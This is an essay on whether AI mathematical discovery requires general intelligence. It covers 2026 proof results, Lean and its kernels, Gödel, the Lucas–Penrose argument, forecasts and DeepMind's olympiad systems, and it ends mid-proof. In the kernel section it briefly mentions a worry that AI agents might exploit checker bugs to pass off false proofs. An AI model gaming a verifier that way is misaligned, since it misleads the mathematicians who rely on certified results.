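# Mathematical research as a test of whether discovery needs general intelligence

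## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

In discussions of computers, "general intelligence" means the ability to do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. Many people have held that a machine would need this ability before it could make real discoveries. Mathematics is a good place to test that belief because mathematicians can usually settle whether a proof is correct, and because AI systems have improved quickly at it. They reached medal standard at a school olympiad in 2024 and proved famous conjectures in 2026.

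The best-known results of 2026 came from models that their makers describe as general-purpose. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company stressed that it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes it as a language model trained for general reasoning. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November while working with its model Claude.

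A company that sells one model for every purpose will use it on mathematics whether or not the model's breadth helps. So we can't tell, just because these models produced the proofs, whether their breadth was necessary.

### Two senses of "general"

The word "general" can describe either how a system was built or the range of things it does well. A *general-purpose model* is an AI model built and trained for broad use, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. A system is *general in competence* if it can perform at a skilled human level across most kinds of intellectual work, however it was built. A *specialised system* is one built or trained for one kind of task, such as proving statements in a formal language.

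A general-purpose model can fall well short of general competence. In March, Klowden and Tao (2026) wrote in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* that the same AI that reaches the answer to a complex problem more reliably than human experts may also assert that all odd numbers are prime. Human mathematicians stop making that sort of error early in their training. The example may be out of date, since Klowden and Tao also wrote that deep conjectures were still out of reach of a fully autonomous AI, and OpenAI's announcement followed about two months later. Still, it shows why broad training is poor evidence that a model is equally able across tasks.

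Specialisation is also a matter of degree. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) sort the AI systems that work on mathematics into four overlapping categories: general-purpose models, models with extra training on mathematical text, models that reason at length before answering, and pipelines that produce formal proofs. OpenAI's announcement calls its model "general-purpose", which rules out a system built only for mathematics. But it gives no figure for the share of mathematics in the model's training, so the model may still be specialised to some degree.

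### The necessity claim and how to test it

The *necessity claim* is that no system can make real discoveries unless it is generally intelligent. The strong form is that discovery requires general competence, so a machine that proves an important new theorem must also be able to do most other intellectual work. The weaker form is that discovery requires a general-purpose model, even if its broad training produces uneven abilities. Anyone who accepts the strong form will normally accept the weaker one, since it is hard to see how a system built for one task could be good at most tasks.

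The unit-distance proof gives the weaker form some appeal. Its main ingredients came from algebraic number theory, which few people expected to bear on points in a plane, and a model trained on a wide range of text might be more likely to make such a connection. But both subjects are mathematics, and a system that knew all of mathematics and nothing about law, cookery or French could in principle have made the same connection. The example therefore supports the value of breadth within mathematics more than the value of breadth in general.

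Computer scientists call a task *AI-complete* if they believe that only a machine with general intelligence could do it. They adapted the term from "NP-complete", which describes a precisely defined class of hard computational problems, but AI-completeness has no precise definition. Earlier researchers applied the label to computer vision and to understanding ordinary language.

The necessity claim is that every system that makes a discovery is general. One discovery by a narrow system would refute it, and no number of discoveries by general systems can prove it. When a general-purpose model finds a proof, this shows that such a model suffices, but not whether a narrower system would have found it too.

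| What happens | Strong form (needs general competence) | Weaker form (needs a general-purpose model) |
|---|---|---|
| A specialised system makes an accepted discovery | Refuted | Refuted |
| A general-purpose model without general competence makes one | Refuted | Unaffected |
| A generally competent general-purpose model makes one | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Specialised systems fail for a long time, with comparable resources | Some support | Support |

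A discovery counts as an exception only if it is an *autonomous result*, one for which humans supplied the problem but no mathematical ideas. If humans also supplied ideas, the general intelligence that the machine lacked may have come from them. The 1976 proof of the Four Colour Theorem was not an autonomous result. A computer worked through an enormous number of cases, but, as Liu points out, it followed a strategy by which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had already reduced the problem to finitely many.

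The problem also has to be open, meaning that it has no known published answer. A database entry marked "open" shows only that the editor knows of no answer. *Contamination* means that a solution, or most of one, is present in the literature that a model trained on or can search. A model that repeats such a solution has retrieved an existing result rather than discovered a new one.

Whether discovery needs general intelligence depends heavily on what counts as a "discovery". In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved that every Robbins algebra is Boolean, which settled a question about two systems of logical axioms that had been open since the 1930s. EQP was narrow software that could only search through the consequences of equations. If its proof counts as a discovery, it is a counterexample to both forms of the necessity claim.

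Liu would dispute that conclusion, or at least its importance. He classes EQP with brute-force search, in which the computer proposes no new ideas and only works faster than a person could. The distinction is reasonable, but it could lead people to discount anything a narrow system finds. Klowden and Tao recall that people regarded chess as a good measure of intelligence until programs beat the masters by mechanical search, and then largely dropped the test. If "real discovery" excludes whatever a narrow system finds, the necessity claim becomes true by definition and no evidence can count against it. A defender may fairly restrict the claim to proofs that contain a new idea, provided that other mathematicians judge the novelty from the proof, regardless of what kind of system wrote it.

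Mathematicians can at least agree on whether an argument is correct. Klowden and Tao give the example of Edward Nelson, who claimed in 2011 that the Peano axioms, the standard rules for whole numbers, contradict one another. Hardly any mathematician believed him, but the dispute was still settled on the merits. Others pointed out a subtle flaw in his argument, and Nelson agreed and withdrew the claim.

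Evidence for the necessity claim is harder to collect. Specialised systems would have to fail over a long period despite receiving money, computing power and expert attention similar to what general-purpose models receive. Otherwise, the failures might only reflect where the investment went. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that most of the evidence on AI's mathematical ability did not come from controlled conditions, that developers announce successes and not failures, and that they often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help. Such a published record can supply a counterexample if a single case is well documented, but it can hardly establish that a whole class of systems failed despite comparable resources.

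### The stages of research

So far "discovery" has meant proving something new. Mathematicians do a good deal besides. Liu, who works in Stanford's mathematics department, divides research into six stages that feed back into one another:

- finding questions and conjectures: noticing a pattern and proposing a statement that would explain it
- proving: proving or disproving the statement, or computing an answer
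- checking: making sure that the solution is correct
- understanding: working out why the proof works, which idea in it is new, and how it connects to other results
- explaining: writing papers, giving talks and teaching
- applying: using the result elsewhere in mathematics or outside it

Tao divides mathematical work differently, following a problem from solution through verification and communication until mathematicians have digested the result and absorbed it into the standard theory of the field. He considers this last step the slowest and most valuable, and observes that AI tools depend on it because they learn from the theories it produces. He also treats theory building as a separate activity, at least as important as solving problems.

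The stages differ in what they demand. An essay in Physics World argues that posing problems takes a broader set of skills than solving them. It adds that some solutions need new mathematical objects and tools, as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did, so proving may include building theory. The mathematician David Bessis goes further in *The fall of the theorem economy*, offering one of his own theorems as a counterexample to the idea that proof is the hard part of the job. He knew it was true from the moment he conceived it, and the preliminaries amounted to rewriting a dozen or so classical papers with slightly more general axioms.

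In the unit-distance case the division of labour is fairly clear, and the model carried out one of the six stages. Erdős asked the question. OpenAI's staff included it in a collection of his problems that they were using to test the model, and the model produced a remarkable proof. A group of outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. Will Sawin of Princeton sharpened the result by working out a figure that the original proof had left unspecified.

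Most of the evidence about AI concerns proving and checking, the stages that Liu's own systems address. He notes that these have traditionally been the most visible part of research, and they are also the easiest to score. Klowden and Tao point out that motivation, heuristics and the trial and error behind a proof are harder to verify automatically, which makes them harder to train for, and that the published literature records little of them for a model to learn from. Results about proofs therefore would not settle whether the necessity claim is true of choosing good questions, even if they showed that it is false of proving.

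### Models, training and harnesses

A *language model* is a program that continues text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Liu writes it as a function

$$p_\theta : \mathcal{V}^{\mathrm{Fin}} \to \Delta(\mathcal{V})$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the fixed vocabulary of tokens, $\mathcal{V}^{\mathrm{Fin}}$ is the set of all finite sequences of tokens, and $\Delta(\mathcal{V})$ is the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions.

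A *reasoning model* is a language model that spends extra computation when answering, usually by writing out long working before giving an answer. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. Developers commonly train such models with *reinforcement learning*: the model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best when scoring is quick and reliable. Two good sources of scores in mathematics are problems with known numerical answers and proofs that a computer can check.

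The model by itself only produces text. The rest of a working system is the *harness*, software that gives the model tools, memory, repeated attempts and checking. For example, if the model writes a request to search the literature, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. Liu gives the standard definition, that an agent is a model plus a harness.

A harness can change the outcome a good deal. Liu reports that GPT-5.5 Pro, used through its ordinary web interface at the strongest setting, gave a wrong proof for a problem about algebraic groups, while GPT-5.5 inside a harness named Rethlas produced a correct one in 44 minutes. In Rethlas, one copy of the model writes a proof, and a second copy, which hasn't seen how the proof was produced, checks it and returns a list of errors and gaps. This repeats until the second copy finds none. Liu helped develop Rethlas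 and made the comparison himself, so it is better evidence that a harness can matter than of how much it usually does.

Harnesses also make it harder to tell general-purpose systems from specialised ones. Rethlas contains a general-purpose model, but its designers wrote its instructions for mathematical research and connected it to a search engine over millions of published theorems and other mathematical statements. A success by Rethlas therefore cannot show that the model's breadth was enough on its own. This is why it matters that OpenAI described its unit-distance model as having no scaffolding for searching through proof strategies.

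In August 2026, Anthropic used a large harness to have a team of Claude agents write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check. The agents worked in parallel for eleven days, writing intermediate statements, checking one another's statements and proving them. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was a single line stating the goal. Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the run is evidence more about checking mathematics than about discovering it.

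### Lean, Mathlib and the kernel

A *formal proof* is a proof written in a programming language so that a computer can check every step. Most of the recent AI work uses *Lean*, a language and proof checker created by Leonardo de Moura. A complete Lean theorem can be very short:

```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 :=
  rfl
```

The first line gives the theorem's name and, after the colon, its statement. The second line is the proof. `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains that Lean's *kernel*, the small trusted program that accepts or rejects each step, evaluates both sides, gets 2 each time and accepts the proof. If the statement were 1 + 1 = 3, the kernel would reject `rfl`.

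Research proofs contain far more than this, and people rarely write them at the level of detail the kernel checks. They use *tactics*, commands such as "argue by induction" or "rewrite using this equation", which build the detailed proof automatically. Mistakes by a tactic or an AI do not endanger the result because, as Jiang and colleagues explain, acceptance depends on the kernel's check of the finished proof. In *Lean*, lecture notes from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Freer and Subramanian (2026) consider this design a natural fit for AI-assisted mathematics because only the small kernel has to be trusted, not whatever produces the proof.

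Formal proofs also need existing definitions and theorems to build on. Lean's shared library of these is *Mathlib*, which volunteers maintain and human experts review. According to Liu, it covers much of the undergraduate curriculum and a substantial amount of graduate-level material. Later authors can use whatever one group adds without proving it again. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) gives the example of a workshop that formalised the prime number theorem. The theorem was old, and much of the value lay in the definitions and lemmas that the participants added to the library.

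A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that very few serious ones were found in Lean's kernel for many years, until 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. The developers responded by having several independent programs check the same proof, reasoning that these were unlikely to share a mistake. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October Lean came with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a proof of its own consistency that assumes only that the underlying set theory is consistent. Claude wrote this proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Some people worried that AI agents would exploit kernel bugs to pass off false proofs, but Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless somebody had asked it to.

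No kernel, however reliable, can establish that the formal statement means what its author intended. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what its statement means, and Lean can answer only the first. For example, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, presents two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and when *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3 the two sides are equal, so the statement is false.

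Lean will compile that statement, because a false statement is still meaningful. It will reject any proof of the statement but would accept a proof of its negation, and Klowden and Tao describe how an AI might in this way produce a formally certified "disproof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Every step would be valid, and the only error would be in the translation from ordinary mathematics, where *a*, *b* and *c* start at 1 by convention.

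A mathematician who knows Lean would spot the slip in a two-line statement, but statements can be much longer. Xena examined a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. The statement relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that were not yet in Mathlib. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it before the proof appeared, so *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, could certify both statement and proof within a day.

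The code may also prove something other than the headline result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers, many of them with Lean code. Of 290 theorems that came with code, Xena counted around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Even when the code states the right theorem, its proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. If so, Lean's acceptance of the code gives no assurance about the argument in the paper.

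## Arguments from logic and computing about what proof requires

The claim that mathematical discovery needs general intelligence is false if taken literally, and logicians have known enough to refute it since the 1930s. Given unlimited time, a program with no intelligence can find every theorem that has a formal proof. Anyone who defends the claim must therefore limit it to searches that are practical to run.

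### Listing every proof

In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel observed in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* that two formal systems covered all the methods of proof then in use, reducing them to a few axioms and mechanical rules. A proof in such a system is a finite string of symbols, and a checker such as Lean's kernel can decide whether a given string obeys the rules. So a program can write out every string of one symbol, then every string of two, and so on, and pass each one to the checker. If the target statement has a proof, the program will eventually reach it.

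The trouble is the cost. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, the number of strings that are 200 symbols long is

$$50^{200} \approx 6 \times 10^{339}$$

or about $10^{340}$. A computer that had tested $10^{18}$ strings a second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than $10^{36}$ of them. And 200 symbols is very short. The Lean proof that 1 + 1 = 2 takes about 40 characters, while the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis reportedly runs, according to Liu, to about 17 million lines. Every extra symbol multiplies the work by 50.

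The program also can't determine when to stop searching for a proof. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can determine, for every formula of logic, whether it is provable (quoted in the blog post *godels lost letter*, 2009). Searching for a disproof at the same time helps only if the axioms settle the question. Gödel had shown that any consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable, and the search runs forever on those statements. Mathematicians who keep to the same axioms can't settle them either.

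### Gödel's letter and P versus NP

In March 1956 Gödel (1956) wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann to ask how much of this cost a better method could avoid. Suppose a machine decides, for any formula *F* and number *n*, whether *F* has a proof *n* symbols long, and let $\psi(F, n)$ be the number of steps it needs. Then

$$\varphi(n) = \max_F \psi(F, n)$$

is the number of steps for the hardest formula. Gödel asked how fast $\varphi(n)$ grows for the best possible machine. If it grew only in proportion to $n$ or $n^2$, he wrote, a machine could completely replace the mathematician's mental work on yes-or-no questions. One would pick an *n* so large that, if the machine found nothing, further thought would be pointless. For a proof of 200 symbols, $n^2$ is 40,000. For a million symbols it is $10^{12}$, which an ordinary computer gets through in minutes if the constant of proportionality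 is small.

Gödel thought such slow growth was quite possible. The only lower limit he could see was $\varphi(n) \geq k \cdot n$ for some constant *k*, and mathematicians had already found shortcuts of this size for other finite problems. His example was deciding whether a number leaves the same remainder as some perfect square when divided by a given prime. Mathematicians can do this by applying a theorem called the law of reciprocity a few times, instead of trying the squares one by one.

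The letter came to light around 1989. Urquhart (2014), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory*, notes that its question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP, which is still open. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Finding a proof of limited length is in NP because proofs can be checked quickly, and it is one of the hardest problems in NP. So $\varphi(n)$ can stay below a fixed power of *n* only if P = NP. Even then the power might be 100, which would be too slow to be useful in practice.

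A fast enough method would refute the claim that proving needs general intelligence, because a purely mechanical program could then find any proof of reasonable length. But a proof that P ≠ NP would not establish the claim, since $\varphi(n)$ describes the hardest formula of each length and mathematicians rarely work on those. A 2019 draft of Christian Szegedy's *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of SAT solvers, programs that decide whether an expression built from true-or-false variables can be true. That problem is as hard as any in NP, yet the solvers work very well on the expressions that arise in chip design. They also produced a 200-terabyte proof that settled an open question about Pythagorean triples.

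Gödel limited his claim to yes-or-no questions and excluded the choice of axioms. The philosopher Yehuda Rav later imagined a universal decision machine, PYTHIAGORA, to show what such a device would miss. Enayat (2026) explains in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that Rav thought proofs contain methods, constructions and links to other problems that the theorem alone doesn't. A machine of Gödel's kind could at least print the proof, but people might not learn much from it.

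If P ≠ NP, no method of finding proofs is quick for every statement. That would limit human mathematicians as much as computers, unless human insight reaches truths through a process that no computation can reproduce. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that it does.

### The Lucas–Penrose argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind:

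1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and of initial assumptions. Someone could write these down as rules and axioms, so the arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system *S*.
2. If *S* is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, there is a formula *G* that amounts to "this formula is unprovable in *S*". *S* can't prove *G*, because *G* would then be false and *S* would have proved a falsehood.
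3. A person can see that *G* is true, since all it asserts is its own unprovability.
4. Whichever machine we choose, therefore, a person can do something that it can't.

Adding *G* to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the result is a different machine with its own Gödel formula. Lucas makes the same argument about a machine with a rule for adding such formulas indefinitely.

Most critics attack the third step. Gödel's theorem shows only that if *S* is consistent, then *G* is true. A machine can prove this conditional as well as a person can. Work on computer-checked proofs of the incompleteness theorems began with Natarajan Shankar in 1986, according to *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026). To assert *G* itself, the person must also know that *S* is consistent. But by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent *S* can't prove its own consistency, so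 a person whose reasoning is equivalent to *S* can't prove it either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam put this objection to Lucas before Lucas's paper appeared.

Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", which people drop when they notice them. He later argued that we have to assume we are consistent in order to think at all. Neither answer shows that we are consistent, since a necessary assumption can still be false. Paul Benacerraf also objected that *S* might be too complicated for us to work out which formula is its *G*, in which case we could be machines without being able to tell which ones.

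Penrose's 1994 version is meant to work without an outside view of the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets it out roughly as follows. Suppose a formal system *F* captures all my reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, so *F* is sound, and so is *F′*, which is *F* plus the statement that I am *F*. I can therefore see that the Gödel formula of *F′* is true. But I am *F′*, and *F′* can't prove that formula. The contradiction is supposed to show that no such *F* exists.

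This argument also depends on self-knowledge, in this case knowing that one's own reasoning is sound. David Chalmers considers this assumption the argument's most vulnerable point and tries to show that it leads to a contradiction by itself. Drew McDermott points out that Alfred Kempe's false proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879, went unrefuted for eleven years. Penrose replies that only "unassailable" truths count and that mathematicians can correct any errors outside them, but McDermott finds the notion of unassailable truth too vague. Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion in 1951, that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable.

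Sergei Artemov's *Provability of Consistency* (2026) replies with the more unusual argument that a system can prove its own consistency. Peano arithmetic can't prove the single formula "for every *x*, *x* is not the code of a proof that 0 = 1". Artemov objects that this formula is stronger than consistency, because in some models of the axioms *x* also ranges over non-standard "numbers" that encode no actual proof. He replaces it with a series of statements, one for each ordinary number, and constructs a procedure that produces a proof of each. Peano arithmetic can prove that the procedure always works. Artemov concludes that this dismantles the Lucas–Penrose argument.

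I'd expect Lucas to answer that *G* is still unprovable in Peano arithmetic, which Artemov accepts. 

The reply therefore bears mainly on the claim that people can vouch for their own consistency and machines can't.

A machine's proof of a famous conjecture doesn't refute Lucas's argument, because he granted that machines might outdo human minds at any particular task. He called the question they can't answer "rather niggling, even trivial". Even if his argument is sound, it doesn't support the necessity claim. Any theorem that Lean accepts is provable in Lean's fixed system, so it isn't the formula Lucas's argument relies on, which that system can't prove.

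The AI results do count against a broader idea, closer to Penrose's, that mathematicians need a non-computable kind of understanding to find even ordinary theorems. They also make the first step of Lucas's argument look less realistic. Lucas let his machine choose at random only among operations that could not lead to inconsistency. A language model has no such restriction. It sometimes writes falsehoods, which a harness may then catch, much as people catch their own mistakes.

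*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) uses similar logic to prove that AI systems that are accurate and trusted, under formal definitions of both words, must fail on certain problems that humans can solve with provable correctness. The theorem has a narrower purpose than separating human reasoning from every AI system, and it doesn't apply to a system that sometimes errs.

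### Forecasts and what happened

Some early researchers expected computers to prove new theorems long before they could do everything else. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the text of an address that Herbert Simon gave in November 1957. One of its four predictions for the next ten years was that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" (reprinted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). The others concerned chess, music and theories in psychology. The main evidence was a program, written with J. C. Shaw, that found mathematical proofs, but Simon warned that there were still very few successful examples.

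No computer proved the theorem within the ten years that Simon and Newell predicted. The Robbins proof came 39 years after the speech, and whether it was "important" enough is arguable. The unit-distance result was clearly important, but it came more than 68 years after the speech. For the necessity claim, the order of events they expected matters more than the dates. They expected the theorem before machines that could handle the full range of human problems, which they put only in "a visible future". The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to speak of machines that think, learn and create without defining the terms, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in a chapter on Simon.

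Szegedy, a researcher at Google, made almost the opposite connection. In a 2019 draft, he predicted that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning within a decade, most likely by way of a superhuman mathematician. He proposed to get there through *autoformalisation*, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical writing into formal statements and proofs. Better translation would supply more material for training the reasoner, which could then fill larger gaps in the texts to be translated.

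Szegedy argued that mathematical reasoning is reasoning about anything precise. He thought a system able to learn virtually any area of mathematics could probably learn any of the sciences "once they are formalized precisely", and he would accept such a system as a demonstration of general intelligence. He denied that strong results in one area would be enough. His argument allows for a narrow system that makes discoveries, and because it covers only subjects that have been precisely formalised, it excludes most of law, management and daily life.

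The draft concluded that autoformalisation "enables" a human-level mathematical reasoning engine in the next decade. The published version, as quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, was more cautious, with "could enable" in place of "enables". The newsletter also raises the question of which humans set the level, which is fair because most experts in the field know only a few areas well. The abstract of Szegedy's 2020 version still presents autoformalisation as a promising path to general-purpose reasoning in all of mathematics and computer science.

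His prediction about timing was good, at least for proving theorems, since the results of 2026 came within the decade he had given. He was less accurate about the route. He had thought direct translation from text to formal statements brittle and unlikely to work. But in 2022 *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, which he wrote with Wu, Jiang and others, reported that language models could translate 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly. Models trained on broad text thus acquired some skill at formalising before anyone had built the artificial mathematician that was supposed to lead to general reasoning. Their later success in mathematics therefore can't confirm that mathematics was the route to general reasoning.

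Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the Riemann hypothesis. In 2023 the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, in *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning*, named an AI solution as a possible "Holy Grail" for the field, but worried that it might arrive as a million incomprehensible lines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the forecast on the site Metaculus was for the 2040s in July 2026 and for 2035 a week before the November announcement. He suspects that users really expected a somewhat earlier date, though nowhere near 2026, because many don't update their forecasts. Claude's own estimate for a 40-day window was 0.05%.

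The choice of problem is more informative than these dates, which don't show whether the forecasters thought a proof would require general intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. One could reasonably suspect that the famous problems AI solved earlier were ones that happened to suit it, but that suspicion is harder to maintain about a problem chosen beforehand.

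### What would make the search affordable

Without a fast method that works for every statement, a prover needs guidance about which possibilities to try. A guide that reduces the choices at each of the 200 positions from 50 to 2 still leaves $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$, strings. If the guide leaves 1.1 choices on average, the total falls to about 200 million, which a laptop could check.

Good intermediate statements reduce the search even more. If the guide can divide the proof into ten independent lemmas of 20 symbols each, with two choices per symbol, the search covers only about ten million strings. But finding those lemmas may be the hard part, and mathematicians would usually say that is where the ideas lie.

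Liu describes the learned models that choose the next step in a formal proof as having a form of intuition, and concedes that the line between clever search and genuine intelligence is debatable. Unlimited search is logically guaranteed to succeed, but we can't deduce from this what a model needs in order to make the search practical. Experience with proofs alone might be enough, or the model might need the broad competence that discovery requires under the necessity claim. Only trials with actual systems can distinguish these possibilities.

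## Results at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The best-known early trials took place at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a school contest that dates from 1959. Countries send teams of six pupils, who work alone on six problems over two days, with four and a half hours for three problems each day. The organisers set new problems every year in algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that 58 of the 609 contestants in 2024 reached the gold-medal threshold of 29.

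Olympiad problems require little knowledge beyond school mathematics, but the harder ones need an idea that isn't apparent from the question. They are therefore a fair test of whether a narrowly trained system can come up with such ideas. Solving them isn't discovery, because the setters already have solutions.

### AlphaGeometry

In geometry the missing idea is often a point or line that the problem doesn't mention. Suppose we want to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. If we mark the midpoint of the third side and join it to the opposite corner, we get two smaller triangles with matching sides, and the rest of the proof is routine.

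*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a system that divides the work in the same way. A deduction engine, ordinary software with fixed rules, derives everything it can from the given facts. If the desired conclusion isn't among the results, a language model proposes a new point and the engine tries again. This repeats until the system reaches the conclusion or a set limit.

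The language model had to learn which points are worth adding, and hardly any geometry proofs existed in a form that a computer could read. So the researchers made their own:

1. A program drew nearly a billion random sets of premises, each describing some points and lines.
2. The deduction engine worked out what followed from each set.
3. For every conclusion, the program traced the deductions backwards to find the premises that the conclusion depended on.
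4. Some of those premises introduced points that the conclusion didn't mention. The program moved them into the proof, where they served as examples of a useful construction.

This produced about 100 million different theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which contained a construction. The language model learned only from this material, with no human proofs or ordinary prose.

Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 geometry problems from past IMOs. The engine solved 14 by itself, 18 with human-written rules of thumb for choosing constructions, and 25 with the language model. GPT-4, a much broader model, solved none alone, and the engine solved only 15 when GPT-4 suggested constructions. But GPT-4 had seen just a few examples of the task, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of relevant training than for any drawback of breadth.

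In plane geometry, experience of proofs in that subject alone was enough to guide the search. But plane geometry is unusually confined. The blog post *AlphaProof and the IMO* points out that its objects are all points, lines, angles or circles with standard relationships to one another, and says this makes the success less surprising. Even excluding combinatorial problems, a quarter of the IMO's geometry problems could not be expressed in AlphaGeometry's language.

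AlphaGeometry produced one new result, a more general version of a 2004 problem. Its tracing procedure, a mechanical part of the system, showed that a premise in the team's translation of the problem was unnecessary. This is at most a very modest discovery.

AlphaGeometry 2 had a faster engine, a language that could express more problems, and about ten times as much synthetic training data as the original AlphaGeometry. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that it solved 84% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, while the original solved 54%.

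### AlphaProof and the 2024 contest

For the other subjects, Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean. It combines a language model with AlphaZero, a reinforcement-learning method that had earlier mastered chess, shogi and Go. *AlphaProof and the IMO* compares proving a theorem to playing a game in which each line of Lean is a move and the system wins if Lean accepts the finished proof. A neural network estimates which moves are promising, and a tree search explores where they lead several moves ahead.

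A chess program can practise by playing itself, but a prover needs a supply of problems, and few existed in Lean. The developers solved this as follows:

1. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Some translations changed the meaning, which did little harm, since a different problem is still practice.
2. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement.
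3. Whenever Lean accepted one, the training program used it to improve the network, and this brought harder problems within reach.
4. During the contest, AlphaProof also generated variations on the problem in hand and trained on the ones it managed to prove, until it found a full solution.

Many IMO problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. For these, Gemini proposed many candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to prove or refute each one. So AlphaProof was a specialised system that relied on a general-purpose model for two supporting jobs.

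It also relied on people to translate the six contest problems into formal language. This can be quick. Myers's *Imo2024P2* states Problem 2 in a few lines of Lean, making *a* and *b* positive integers to exclude zero and leaving the set of solutions blank. But Problem 5, about a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters, took the team more than a day, because the snail's "strategy" is natural to talk about but awkward to define in Lean.

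Together the two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the problems, marked the solutions by the IMO's rules. The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others, whereas contestants had nine hours for all six.

AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the formal version. Its proof added a point *E* that makes a right angle with two corners of the triangle. The human solution in Chen's *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (2024) instead adds a reflection of one corner. AlphaProof solved the two algebra problems and the number theory problem. Neither system solved either combinatorics problem.

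### Where Problem 2 needed an idea

AlphaProof's number theory problem shows what kind of idea an olympiad problem can require. It asks for which positive integers *a* and *b* the sequence

$$\gcd(a^n + b,\; b^n + a), \qquad n = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$$

eventually stops changing. Here gcd means the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides both. If *a* = *b* = 1, every term is 2. If *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, the first six terms are 5, 1, 1, 1, 35, 1. A little experimenting suggests that (1, 1) is the only pair that works, and the difficulty is to prove it.

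The idea is to look at the number $M = ab + 1$, which appears nowhere in the question. The rest of the proof, as Chen gives it, goes like this:

1. *M* shares no factor with *a* or *b*. By a standard result, Euler's theorem, there are therefore values of *n*, as large as we like, for which $a^n$ and $b^n$ both leave remainder 1 when divided by *M*. Choose one.
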